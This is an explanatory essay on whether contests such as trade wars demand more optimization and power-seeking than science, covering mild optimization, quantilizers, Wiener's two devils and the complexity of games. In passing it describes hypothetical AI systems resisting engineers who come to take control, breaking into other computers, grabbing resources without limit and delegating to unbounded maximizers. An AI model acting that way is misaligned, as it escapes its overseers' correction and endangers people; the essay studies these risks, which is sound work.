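# Adversarial and scientific tasks: how much optimization each demands

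## Optimization, power-seeking and the argument about opponents

In an adversarial task, such as a war, a trade dispute or an election, another agent tries to make the person attempting it fail. Science is mostly what decision theorists call a game against nature, in which chance or fixed fact settles the uncertain part of the problem, not another agent with its own aims. Some people think that contests reward extreme optimization and the pursuit of power, while work on a protein or a proof only has to be good enough. Whether they are right matters to artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers because it bears on which jobs people could give to AI systems that try only moderately hard.

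### An enzyme and a trade war

Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. To design one for a reaction that no natural enzyme handles, a chemist can start with the transition state, the short-lived arrangement of atoms through which the reaction passes, and work out where a few amino acids would have to sit to stabilize it. This minimal active site, called a theozyme, needs a whole protein to hold it in place, so early designers grafted theozymes into natural proteins and used software to search for the amino acids that best stabilized the arrangement. Benjamin Smith and Roberto Chica, who review this work in *Protein engineering*, report that the first designs had only modest activity, partly because the scoring functions, the formulas the software used to rank candidates, were inaccurate. The usual remedy, according to *Computational enzyme design by catalytic motif scaffolding*,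 is to screen large numbers of variants and improve the best by directed evolution, which means repeated rounds of mutation and selection.

Designing an enzyme therefore takes a lot of search and a good model of the chemistry. The reaction stays the same during the work, and the chemist can stop once a variant catalyzes it fast enough.

The trade war between the United States and China has gone differently (Hindustan Times, *A timeline of Trump and Xi's journey from tariff war*). In February 2025 Donald Trump put a 10% duty on Chinese goods, and China answered with levies on American fuel and cars and export curbs on five metals. The American duty rose to 20% in March. In April Trump announced a further 34%, China matched it, and both governments then went to 84% and on to 125%. Talks in Geneva in May cut the American total from 145% to 30% and the Chinese rate from 125% to 10%. In October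 China widened its controls on rare earths, and Trump replied with another 100% tariff and export controls on software. Later that month the two countries agreed a truce, which they extended by two months in November 2026. Porter (2026), in *The trade war with China is not over*, writes that both are now focused on gaining an advantage in the next round.

To win a dispute like this, a government must predict how the other will respond, and it helps to control something the other cannot easily do without. It is hard to name a tariff rate at which either side could have considered its task complete.

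### Optimization and how to measure it

Optimization means selecting an action, plan or design from many possibilities because it scores well on some criterion. The chemist and the trade minister both do it. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a way to measure how much each does. If a fraction *p* of all possible outcomes are at least as good, by the optimizer's preferences, as the one achieved, the amount of optimization is log₂(1/*p*) bits of selection. Each additional bit halves that fraction, so achieving a one-in-a-million outcome takes about 20 bits.

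Suppose a chemist can vary four positions in an enzyme, with twenty possible amino acids at each. That makes 20⁴, or 160,000, variants. If ten of them would work, *p* is one in 16,000 and finding one takes about 14 bits. If the chemist will accept a slower enzyme, and 2,500 variants are fast enough, *p* is one in 64 and the task takes 6 bits.

The figure depends on what counts as the unoptimized starting point. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which reviews several proposals, represents that starting point as a default distribution over the outcomes that would follow if the agent did nothing or took some default action. A chemist who starts from proteins already known to fold has excluded most of the useless variants and so needs fewer bits.

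Bits also measure how small the target is, not how much work it takes to hit it. A chemist who tested the 160,000 variants in random order would need roughly 15,000 tests, on average, to find one of the ten. A chemist with a good model of the active site might need a handful. Both would have made a 14-bit selection. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay distinguishes optimization power, which an observer can work out from the result, from optimization effort, which depends on the search method.

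In a trade war, nobody can list the possible plans, let alone count the good ones, and how good a plan is depends on the other government's reply. Yudkowsky concedes that the measure cannot be calculated exactly for the great majority of real problems, and treats it as an ideal to reason with. *The ground of optimization* gives a rival definition that needs no such count. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, despite disturbances. A team building a house fits this definition, since the house goes up even if it rains.

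### Mild optimization

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal until the result is good enough, rather than trying to get the highest possible score. *Mild optimization*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a user asking an AI to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer would stop once it had painted the car.

Giving an AI a modest goal isn't enough to stop it from seeking resources without limit. Suppose the AI scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. This goal is bounded, meaning that some finite achievement fully meets it. But the AI can never be quite certain that the car is pink, and it ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance. Repainting the car, guarding it and painting a few thousand spares would each make success slightly more likely. As long as each extra unit of energy slightly improves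 the chance of success, an AI that maximizes its expected score will use all the energy it can reach.

The limit therefore has to be on effort. Bounded effort is a cap on how much optimization an agent applies to a goal, whatever the goal is. Letting the AI accept any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success permits mild optimization but doesn't require it, because a plan with a 0.99999999 chance also qualifies, and so does building a second AI that maximizes.

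A more promising device is the quantilizer, proposed by the researcher Jessica Taylor. Roughly, it ranks the options and picks one at random from, say, the best 1%, instead of seeking the single best. In Yudkowsky's unit, narrowing the field to the top hundredth is log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, and the designer can set that number beforehand. If the chemist's 160,000 variants are ranked accurately, the quantilizer draws from the top 1,600. Only ten of those do the job, so a single draw succeeds one time in 160. The remaining 7.3 bits must come from another source, such as a laboratory that tests one draw after another. Whether a mild optimizer can do a task thus depends on how many bits the task takes and on who or what supplies them.

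plex and TurnTrout (2020), editors of a short reference entry on the subject, present mild optimization as a way of softening Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to come apart from what people wanted it to measure once somebody optimizes for it. The poor scoring functions of the early enzyme designers are a harmless reminder that measures are often flawed. Nobody yet knows how to make mildness last. As Arbital explains, an agent that is content with good enough may also be content to hand its work over to an agent that is not.

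### Power-seeking

Power-seeking means acquiring resources, influence or options because they help with many different goals. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has, since an agent with more options is more likely to have a good one. It also uses a list from the philosopher Nick Bostrom of things that would help an agent with almost any goal: continuing to exist, protecting its goals from change, thinking better, and having more technology and resources. Turner and colleagues made a similar argument mathematically in 2019.

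An agent can do harm without seeking power. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that runs an electrical grid and, through some fault in its objectives, sends electricity only to town A during certain storms, leaving town B without. The AI would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or resisted engineers who came to take the grid away from it.

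### Why alignment researchers ask

Much of the worry in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their designers intend, is about systems that optimize very hard for a slightly wrong goal and gather power in the process. If the hard and valuable tasks need only bounded optimization, people could have an AI do them without building such a system. *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of an online introduction to the safety of brain-like AI, mentions the possibility of an AI whose only goal is a narrow job, such as designing a better solar cell, and that does not take over the world to do it. Others doubt that bounded optimization is enough for hard science. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, argue that projects on the scale of curing cancer have enormous search spaces in which very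 few sequences of actions succeed, and that a system able to find them will have to pursue goals robustly, despite unforeseen obstacles.

Researchers have not agreed on which tasks are safe to hand over to an AI. In the discussion under *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post about why plans for hard tasks so often involve gathering resources, the AI researcher Richard Ngo listed nine tasks, ranging from beating a grandmaster at chess, through proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and curing cancer, to taking over the galaxy. He thought that chess plainly does not need a dangerous AI, granted that taking over the galaxy probably does, and asked why curing cancer would. One commenter replied that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Another pointed to competition, arguing that a program might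 earn a billion dollars just by playing the stock market well, but that a company selling a real product in an industry full of rivals could probably succeed only with a dangerous algorithm, since outwitting competitors is close to outwitting people in general.

### The argument about opponents

The remark about competitors suggests drawing the line at the presence of an opponent. Spelled out, the argument for drawing it there has four premises:

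1. An opponent makes a problem harder than nature does.
2. Success against an opponent is relative, so more optimization always pays.
3. Opposition makes power and deception useful.
4. Scientific tasks have a fixed standard, and it is possible to solve them without steering the world.

Conclusion: bounded optimization is enough for science, and it is not enough for strategy.

This argument is a reconstruction. No single author gives it in this form, and several of the people whose remarks it draws on would reject the conclusion.

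Premise 1 is based on the idea that an opponent looks for the place where it can do the most damage, while bad luck can strike anywhere. For example, in February 2025 China restricted exports of metals that matter to defence and clean energy. Fewer plans survive the most damaging reply an opponent can find than survive ordinary luck, so finding a good plan takes more bits of selection.

Premise 2 depends on whether success is absolute or relative. Absolute success means reaching a fixed standard, as when an enzyme runs at the required rate. Relative success means doing better than a rival, who can always improve. A tariff of 34% put the United States ahead only until China matched it. This distinction is separate from difficulty. A problem might take 40 bits of selection to solve and then need no further work, while two weak players might never have a reason to stop competing, even if each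 step is easy.

Premise 3 concerns the kind of plan that wins. Carlsmith describes an OpenAI experiment that trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek among movable blocks and ramps. Neither team got any reward for handling the objects, but both learned to take control of them. The hiders even locked away ramps they had no direct use for, because the seekers could have used them to get over the walls. An agent with a rival can benefit from controlling what the rival needs as well as what it needs itself. Deception falls under the same premise, because a false belief can lead an opponent into a mistake, while lying has no effect on a chemical reaction.

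Premise 4 contains two claims, one about the standard and one about the means. A proof that a computer can check is the clearest case of both, which is why Ngo and Yudkowsky began with theorem-proving when they debated the point in 2021. Much of science is less clear-cut. Carlsmith himself lists designing and running successful experiments alongside achieving political and military goals, as things that go better with planning based on a model of the world, and doesn't sort tasks in this way.

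The argument's conclusion that strategy needs unbounded optimization follows, if it does, from the three premises about opponents. Its conclusion that science can do without such optimization depends only on premise 4, so someone could accept everything the argument claims about war and trade and still think that curing cancer needs an AI that optimizes without bound.

### Defence

The argument so far concerns an agent that sets out to win. Many parties to a contest did not choose it and want only to keep what they have. That aim is bounded, but they may not be able to achieve it with bounded effort while somebody else optimizes strongly against them. For example, a government in a trade dispute might want only a steady supply of rare earths for its factories, so it builds up two years' stock and stops there. If the rival government keeps searching for ways round the stockpile, this year's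 safe margin may be too thin by next year, and the defender's effort will have to rise with the attacker's. Defence may also take little effort, if one sensible precaution outlasts many attempts to get past it.

For AI, the question is whether people who run only mild optimizers could resist someone who runs a system without such limits. That question would remain open even if every scientific task needed only mild optimization, because a laboratory that limits its own systems cannot control what its rivals build.

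## What makes a task adversarial

### Wiener's two devils

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), the mathematician Norbert Wiener uses two devils to explain the difference between nature and an opponent. He writes that the scientist is always playing a game against disorganization, and asks which kind of devil this enemy is. The Manichaean devil, named after a religion that saw the world as a battle between good and evil powers, is determined to win. It bluffs, keeps its policy secret and changes that policy as soon as its opponent begins to work it out. The Augustinian devil, named after St Augustine, who thought of evil as an absence of good, is only a measure of the scientist's own weakness. Uncovering it may take all of his resources, but it won't then change its behaviour to confuse him.

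Wiener thinks nature is the Augustinian devil, and he quotes Einstein's remark that God may be subtle but isn't plain mean. He compares the Manichaean devil to a poker player. Citing John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, he says poker players bluff partly to win with a bad hand and partly to stop the others from being certain that they never bluff.

Wiener concludes that a physicist can repeat an experiment without fear that nature will discover his methods, so the quality of his work depends on his best moments. A chess player's results depend on his worst moments, because an alert opponent can beat him after one mistake. Wiener admits that he did effective work in science while carelessness kept spoiling his chess.

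This difference can be large. The chemist in the previous section, who picks enzyme variants at random from the top 1%, has a 1 in 160 chance of success on each draw. In 160 draws, she has nearly two chances in three of finding a variant that works, and the failures use up only time and materials. A chess player who finds a sound move 99 times in 100 has about the same chance of getting through forty moves without a blunder.

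Wiener's contrast depends on the physicist being able to try again, but some tasks without an opponent allow only one attempt. One wrong instruction can end a Mars landing mission, for example. An alert opponent is a common reason why a lapse is fatal, but not the only one. Having an opponent doesn't always make a lapse fatal either, since a chess player can survive a blunder that the other player misses.

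Wiener had worked on a problem that fell between his two devils. In September 1940, during the German air raids on Britain, he offered his services to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, and went on to design a device for predicting where a bomber would be. According to *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), a shell could take up to twenty seconds to reach its target, so a gunner who aimed at the plane's present position was sure to miss. The pilot was an opponent, but the device predicted his path much as a forecaster predicts the weather. It recorded the plane's motion over some tens of seconds and extrapolated from the statistics, without distinguishing between swerves caused by the pilot, the plane's design or a gust of wind.

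According to Wiener, no amount of skill could have predicted the path of a plane that was free to dodge in any way. But a pilot who turns too sharply blacks out, and his training gives him habits that show even when he is trying to escape. These regularities helped less than Wiener had hoped. Data from one pilot were a poor guide to another, and his predictor never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead. According to an essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books, in 1942 he tried and failed to model a fighter pilot's evasive manoeuvres with two spotlights in a darkened classroom, one moving automatically and the other steered by hand to follow it. A human enemy is therefore partly predictable, as nature is, but the more freely he can vary what he does, the less a gunner can rely on that.

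### Four properties

The word "adversarial" covers at least four properties, and a task can have any of them without the others.

One is that the other side responds to what you do. If nothing responds, the task is to choose the option *x* with the highest score:

max over *x* of *f*(*x*).

If an opponent sees your choice and then makes the move *y* that hurts you most, the task becomes:

max over *x* of min over *y* of *f*(*x*, *y*).

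Suppose a farmer must plant a whole field with one crop, and his profit depends on whether water is scarce or plentiful. The profits below are invented and given in thousands of dollars.

| Crop | Water scarce | Water plentiful | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Maize | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Sorghum | 40 | 30 | 30 |

If the farmer knows that water will be plentiful, he plants rice and makes 100. Now suppose a hostile neighbour upstream controls the water and acts after seeing what the farmer has planted. The neighbour will cut off the water to rice or maize, and flood the field if it contains sorghum. The farmer can count only on the worst result in each row, so his best choice is sorghum, which guarantees him 30. This guarantee can never be higher than the best result for any fixed supply of water, because the lowest number in a row is never higher than the others in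 it.

The formula with the minimum assumes that the neighbour wants the farmer to lose as much as possible. A neighbour who only wants water for his own fields also responds, perhaps by taking more of it in years when the farmer's crop needs less. To predict him, the farmer has to work out what is best for the neighbour.

Success in a task can depend on how well others do without the task being adversarial. In a cycling time trial, riders start one at a time, and a rider's place depends on how her time compares with the others', but the other riders can't affect how fast she goes.

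Some tasks are adversarial only in the sense that success depends on the worst case rather than the average. A bridge, for example, has to withstand the worst storm it is likely to face. A bridge that is very strong on an average day but collapses once in ten years is a failure, even though no one is attacking it.

Finally, somebody may hide or falsify information on purpose. An archaeologist who examines a forged fossil faces deliberate deception, even if the forger died long ago and can no longer respond. Hiding information can also help the person who hides it, though the farmer would gain nothing by hiding his crop from the weather. Suppose his neighbour has to set the water before seeing what is in the field. If the farmer secretly draws lots to plant sorghum with a probability of six in seven and maize with a probability of one in seven, he will make about 37 on average whatever the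 neighbour does, compared with the 30 he could guarantee when the neighbour was watching.

Different steps of the argument about opponents rely on different properties. The claim that an opponent makes a problem harder than nature does relies on response and on the worst case. The claim that more optimization always helps relies on relative success. The claim that opposition makes power and deception useful relies on response and on the possibility of hiding information. Response matters here because there is no point in controlling or misleading something that doesn't react. A task with only one of the four properties supports only part of the argument.

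### Difficulty, chance, races and bargains

A task can be very difficult without being adversarial. Finding the prime factors of a thousand-digit number is beyond any existing computer, though there is no opponent. Beating a small child at noughts and crosses is easy, but it is adversarial, at least if the child is trying to win.

Chance isn't an opponent either. A hailstorm can ruin the farmer's rice, but planting rice doesn't make hail more likely. He can therefore estimate from past weather how often hail falls, and still rely on that estimate after he chooses what to plant. It would be a mistake to predict the hostile neighbour's behaviour in the same way, because the neighbour's past behaviour was a response to what the farmer had planted then.

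Rivals in a race may never interact. When two laboratories compete to be the first to determine the structure of the same protein, each succeeds only by finishing before the other, but the chemistry is the same as it would be without a rival. The rivalry gives both a reason to hurry. They become opponents in a fuller sense if one starts hiring away the other's staff or buying up the equipment that both need.

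Many dealings between people are mixed-motive, meaning the parties' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. When the United States and China both cut their tariffs at Geneva in May 2025, for example, neither had to lose for the other to gain. Similarly, an employee who asks for a raise has to work out what her boss values, as she would with an opponent, but the boss may be glad to pay more to keep her.

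### Games against nature

Games against nature have no opponent, but decision theorists took much of the mathematics for them from the theory of games between people. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, treated statistics as a problem of deciding what to do when experiments cost money and wrong conclusions cause losses. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Statistical decision theory*, a statistician can view any such problem as a two-player game against nature. In industrial quality control, this approach led to procedures that were as accurate as the older ones but needed, on average, almost half as many observations.

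Statisticians who can attach probabilities to the possible states of nature can choose the option with the lowest average loss. For cases where they can't, Wald studied a rule that treats nature as if it were hostile. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* gives the rule as ranking the options by their worst possible outcomes and choosing the one whose worst outcome is best. The farmer made the same calculation against his neighbour, and under Wald's rule he would still plant sorghum if rain decided the water supply instead.

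Wald's rule can cost the farmer money because it treats the weather as an adversary, which it isn't. Sorghum gives the highest average profit only if the chance of a dry year is above five in seven, or about 71%. If one year in five is dry, rice averages 80 and sorghum 32, so the farmer who follows the rule and plants sorghum gives up 48 a year on average.

Other criteria lead to other crops. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) presents several. Leonard Savage's criterion minimizes the largest possible regret, which is the difference between what a choice earned and what the best choice would have earned in the same conditions. The largest possible regret is 40 for rice, 20 for maize and 70 for sorghum, so a farmer using this criterion plants maize. Leonid Hurwicz proposed averaging each option's best and worst results, weighted by the decision maker's optimism. A farmer who puts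 more than half the weight on the best result will plant rice. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) uses axioms to study such criteria, which lets people compare them by the general principles each one satisfies.

A central objection to Wald's rule, according to Puppe and Schlag (2006), is that it considers only the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. They show that Milnor's axioms still lead to the rule as long as the payoffs possible in different states overlap. If the payoffs in some states are always lower than in all the others, a decision rule can ignore those bad states and still be consistent with the axioms. For example, a farmer whose crops would all fail in an earthquake has no reason to consider earthquakes when choosing what to plant.

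Wiener makes a related point about research. He rejects the suggestion that scientists should play it safe and act as if nature were malicious, because guarding against tricks that nobody will play wastes effort. A scientist who thought like a detective, he writes, would spend most of his time foiling such tricks, so scientists have to be deliberately naive. This is a good reason not to believe that nature is hostile, but using Wald's rule doesn't require that belief. The rule can be sensible for someone who has no idea how likely the bad outcome is and couldn't survive it.

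It also means that a game against nature can have the mathematical form of a contest, including the minimum, even without an opponent. The computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou later used the phrase "games against nature" for a proof that playing against chance can be as hard for a computer as playing against an opponent.

### Seven cases

The table below applies the four properties to seven tasks. The answers are for the usual version of each task.

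| Task | Other side responds | Success is relative | Worst case counts | Information hidden or falsified on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Poker | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Predicting how a protein folds | No | No | No | No |
| A drug against an evolving virus | Yes, but without intent | No | Often | No |
| A patent race | Only if the firms react to each other | Yes | No | Often |
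| An election | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Proving a theorem | No | No | Yes, if it covers every case | No |

Chess and poker are both contests, but they differ in what a player can hide and how much a single mistake matters. Both chess players see the whole board, so a player can hide her plans but not her pieces. She also has to prepare for the strongest reply, because one oversight can lose the game. A poker player can lose many hands and still finish ahead, so her average over the evening matters more than any single result. She has to keep her cards and her betting strategy secret.

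Knowing that a task involves chess doesn't tell us much about whether it is adversarial. Someone solving a problem that asks for checkmate in three moves has to find an answer to every possible reply, including the worst one for them, but no opponent is replying, and the solution is either right or wrong. Someone who plays against a child to teach her isn't trying to make her fail.

Protein folding has none of the four properties. The amino acids fold into the same shape whatever the researcher predicts. But if she enters her prediction in a competition, her success becomes relative to other entrants' predictions, even though the protein and the chemistry don't change. A reasonably accurate prediction may meet a biologist's needs but not win the competition.

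The virus responds to the drug, because the drug kills the susceptible variants and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. One resistant variant may be enough to defeat the treatment, so the worst case matters as well. But the virus has no aims, so the task isn't adversarial if that requires another agent acting to make you fail. Even Wiener, who thought of nature as honest, noticed the difficulty. He writes that a germ may mutate with every appearance of deliberate intention and send doctors back to the start, and he counts himself lucky that physicists don't have this problem.

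In a patent race, only one firm can have the patent, so a firm succeeds only by getting there before its rivals. Whether the firms respond to each other depends on how much they know about each other's work. If they work in secret, each simply works as fast as it can. If a firm learns which compounds a rival is testing, it can file patents on similar ones to block the rival, which may then respond in turn.

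An election has rival candidates who respond to each other and mislead voters about each other's records. Most of the people whose behaviour matters, however, are voters, who react but aren't trying to make anyone fail. Wiener quotes a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, who compared human affairs to games whose rules change over time, partly in response to how the players feel about each result. Dubarle's example was the Gallup poll that wrongly predicted Thomas Dewey would beat Harry Truman in the 1948 American presidential election. A campaign therefore has to deal with changes in how voters behave as well as with its opponents.

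Proving a theorem has one of the four properties in a strict form. A theorem about every whole number is false if it fails for a single one. A mathematician therefore can't settle for a statement that holds on average, and she often tests a proof by imagining an opponent who chooses the most awkward number. But no real opponent changes the numbers when she finds a good argument, and nobody else has to fail for her to succeed.

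So a task's label is a poor guide to whether it demands extreme optimization or rewards the pursuit of power. Anyone who wants to hand a task to an AI system would have to check which of the four properties that version of the task has.

### Opponents who are neither ruthless nor perfect

The formula with the minimum describes an opponent who wants you to fail as badly as possible and never makes a mistake. Few real opponents are like this. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) argue in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* that game theory tends to find pessimistic and expensive solutions because it assumes an opponent who will do the most damaging thing possible and can carry out unlimited computation. Many opponents, they say, are less ruthless and less calculating. Wiener made a similar observation in the 1950s. He wrote that much game theory assumed players with unlimited capabilities,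 while the Soviet Union seemed to be taking into account its opponents' psychological limits, especially how easily they tired.

Adversarial risk analysis is an alternative in which the analyst advises one party to a contest instead of solving the problem for all of them. She models how the opponent thinks and expresses her doubts about the model as probabilities. She then works out how likely the opponent is to make each move and chooses the option with the best average result for her side. If the farmer thinks there is a 30% chance that his neighbour will do his worst, and that water will otherwise be plentiful, rice averages 70, maize 62 and sorghum 30. He should plant sorghum only if he thinks the chance of his neighbour doing his worst is above five in six.

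Banks and colleagues separate three sources of uncertainty. The outcome may depend partly on luck, even when both sides' choices are known. The analyst may not know what the opponent wants, believes or can do. The analyst may also not know how the opponent makes decisions. The opponent might calculate an equilibrium, follow a habit or choose at random, and the analyst can assign a probability to each.

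They illustrate the method with a sealed-bid auction for a rare book, in which Daphne bids against Apollo. If the book is worth *v* to Daphne and she bids *x*, her average profit is (*v* − *x*) times her chance of winning. To use simpler numbers than theirs, suppose that the book is worth $175 to her and that she thinks Apollo's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between $125 and $175. Her best bid is then $150, which wins half the time and gives her an average profit of $12.50. Worst-case reasoning would not help her choose a bid, because in the worst case Apollo outbids her and her profit is zero whether she bids $150 or $50.

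Daphne can also reason about Apollo's reasoning. A level-0 bidder follows a simple rule without thinking about the other side, a level-1 bidder plans a best response to a level-0 bidder, and a level-2 bidder plans a best response to a level-1 bidder. Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely went beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. An opponent who stops at level 2 is much easier to deal with than the perfect one in the formula, so people may be able to handle some contests with less optimization than the worst case requires.

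Researchers have applied the method to protecting ships from Somali pirates, choosing routes for convoys that may be ambushed, and guarding railways. According to Banks and colleagues, all versions of the method take considerable effort, and the hardest quantity to obtain is the probability of each move by the opponent.

Like Wiener's predictor, the method works only as long as the opponent keeps to the pattern in the model. By planting rice because of his 30% estimate, the farmer gives his neighbour more to gain from cutting off the water, and if the neighbour finds out about the estimate, it may stop being true. Banks and colleagues list repeated contests between the same opponents as an open problem, and suggest that the analyst could update her beliefs after each round. Both sides can do that in a long contest, so a model of the opponent that was good enough last year may need more work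 this year.

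## Whether an opponent makes a problem harder to solve

The first premise of the argument about opponents is that an opponent makes a problem harder than nature does. This is true in some senses of "harder" and false in others. The word could mean that a computer needs more steps to find the best plan, that a learner loses more before finding out what works, or that fewer of the possible answers are good enough.

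### Puzzles and games

Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory a computer needs to solve a kind of problem grow as the problem gets bigger. It deals with families of problems, not single ones, so a theorist who studies chess has to imagine it on boards of every size. Costa (2018), in *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles*, defines the main classes roughly as follows:

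- P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. Theorists treat these problems as tractable.
- NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, even if it can't find them that quickly. Sudoku is an example.
- PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
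- EXPTIME contains the problems a computer can solve in exponential time, for example in 2ⁿ steps.

Each class includes the one before it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a computer can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it, so the complete problems are the hardest in the class.

A puzzle with a short solution is in NP because anyone can check the solution by playing its moves. A winning plan against an opponent needs a first move, then an answer to every possible reply, and so on until the end of the game. If a game lasts 20 turns each and your opponent always has ten possible replies, a complete plan has to cover 10²⁰ lines of play. A computer checking a billion of them per second would need about 3,000 years. It wouldn't need much memory, though, because it could check one line at a time and reuse the same memory for the next. Games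 of limited length are therefore usually in PSPACE, and many of them are PSPACE-complete.

The table shows the usual pattern that Demaine and Hearn describe in *Playing Games with Algorithms*. "Limited" means that the number of moves is at most polynomial in the size of the board.

| | Length limited | Length not limited |
|---|---|---|
| One player | NP-complete (Minesweeper) | PSPACE-complete (Rush Hour) |
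| Two players | PSPACE-complete (Othello) | EXPTIME-complete (chess, checkers, Go) |

Adding an opponent makes a problem one complexity class harder, but so does removing the limit on the number of moves. Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to let one of them out, has no opponent. It is still as hard as Othello by this measure, because the solution may take an enormous number of moves.

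Most theorists believe that problems in PSPACE are harder than those in NP or P, but nobody has proved either claim. According to Costa, EXPTIME is the only one of these classes proved to be harder than P. Chess and Go, generalized to boards of any size, therefore provably need exponential time in the worst case, but the extra difficulty of shorter games is a conjecture. These results also concern perfect play from the hardest positions on ever larger boards, which isn't necessary to beat an ordinary opponent at chess.

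Some games with an opponent are easy. In Nim, the players take turns removing any number of tokens from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last token wins. If the heaps contain 3, 4 and 5 tokens, you write the numbers in binary as 011, 100 and 101 and count the ones in each column. The middle column has one, and the others have two. You win by always leaving an even number of ones in every column, so you take two tokens from the heap of 3. Whatever your opponent does next will leave an odd number of ones in some column, and you can make every column even again. This takes very little calculation even for huge heaps, and the opponent's skill makes no difference.

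### When the opponent is chance

In "Games Against Nature" (1985), Papadimitriou replaced the opponent with chance. Feigenbaum (1998) explains the change in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*. In the original game, two players take turns for a polynomial number of rounds, and then a referee decides the winner from the record of the game. Papadimitriou had the second player choose every move by tossing fair coins. An early version of the work, Papadimitriou (1983), calls this player "a disinterested opponent who makes moves at random". The question becomes whether the first player has a strategy that wins at least half the time, rather than whether she can force a win.

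Papadimitriou proved that these games also correspond exactly to PSPACE. In games of this kind, finding the best strategy is therefore as hard against coin tosses as against an evenly matched opponent.

This is because the player still can't know the next reply when she moves. Suppose a doctor sees a patient 20 times and the patient may react to each treatment in ten ways. She has to plan for 10²⁰ possible histories, as many as the player in the earlier example, even though the disease isn't trying to outwit her. In the logical formulas theorists use to study these problems, the change from an opponent to chance is very small. *The Stochastic Arrival Problem* (2022) describes it as replacing "for all" with "for uniformly random".

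A problem's difficulty depends on how often decisions and chance events alternate. *Stochastic Constraint Programming* (2009) considers the case with no decisions and all the chance events in one batch. Determining whether a formula is true at least half the time is then complete for PP, a class that lies between NP and PSPACE. When decisions and chance events alternate over many stages, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete.

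Some of Papadimitriou's examples resemble practical tasks. In one, a traveller must cross a network in which each road may fail before her next step, with a probability that depends on where she is. Deciding whether she has a route plan that succeeds at least half the time is PSPACE-complete, even though no opponent chooses which roads fail.

Mild optimization doesn't always make planning easier. In the worst case, a traveller who only wants a fairly good plan has a problem as hard as finding the best one. Feigenbaum describes a way of building random games in which the best strategy either wins for certain or almost never wins, and telling these two cases apart is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Even someone who would accept half the best possible chance of winning may therefore have to solve a problem that is just as hard. Theorists construct these games to be as difficult as possible,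 so the result doesn't show that most scientific problems are like this.

Chance can also make a game easier. In Hex, where two players try to connect opposite sides of a board by filling in hexagons, finding perfect play is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. According to a blog post, *complexity of games with randomness* (2009), the winning strategy becomes simple if a coin toss decides who moves next. But this doesn't happen in every game. *The Complexity of Games with Randomised Control* (2026) studies games in which players move along a network and a fair coin decides who controls each point, and shows that computing the probability of winning is still PSPACE-hard for one version.

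Papadimitriou's result applies to games in which both players see everything. If each player sees only part of what happens but remembers everything they see, the games can be as hard as any problem in EXPTIME. In 1998 Feigenbaum listed it as an open question whether a random player could replace one of these players without changing the difficulty. Hidden information may therefore add a kind of difficulty that an opponent doesn't add when both players see everything.

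### Easy contests and impossible problems

Some contests are easy to solve even though the players keep their choices secret. When the farmer's hostile neighbour had to set the water before seeing the crop, the farmer did best by drawing lots. To find the right odds, he can write *s*, *m* and *r* for the probabilities of planting sorghum, maize and rice, and look for the largest *v* that satisfies both of these conditions:

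40*s* + 20*m* + 0*r* ≥ *v* (if water is scarce)

30*s* + 80*m* + 100*r* ≥ *v* (if water is plentiful)

The probabilities must be non-negative and add up to 1. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers can solve in polynomial time, even with thousands of crops and of things the neighbour could do. The solution is *s* = 6/7, *m* = 1/7 and *r* = 0, which gives *v* ≈ 37.

Linear programming can solve any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, as long as the whole table of payoffs can be written out. The table for chess can't be written out because it would need a row for every complete plan, so chess can be hard even though linear programming is easy.

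According to *A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2022), there is an efficient way to find an equilibrium between two players with directly opposed interests. With three players, or with two who can both gain or both lose, finding one is PPAD-complete, meaning it belongs to a group of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. By this measure, a purely adversarial contest between two sides is easier to analyse than a trade negotiation.

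Hidden information can make a problem much harder to solve than an opponent can. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, review models in which an agent moves between states and chance influences where it ends up. For example, a robot might cross a warehouse with a slippery floor. If it always knows where it is and how likely it is to slip, a computer can find its best policy in time polynomial in the number of states. The robot might instead know only a range for the chance of slipping at each spot, with an adversary picking the worst value in that range. A computer can still find the best policy in polynomial time, as long as the adversary's choice at one spot doesn't restrict its choices elsewhere and the set of possible values is convex, meaning it includes everything between any two of its members.

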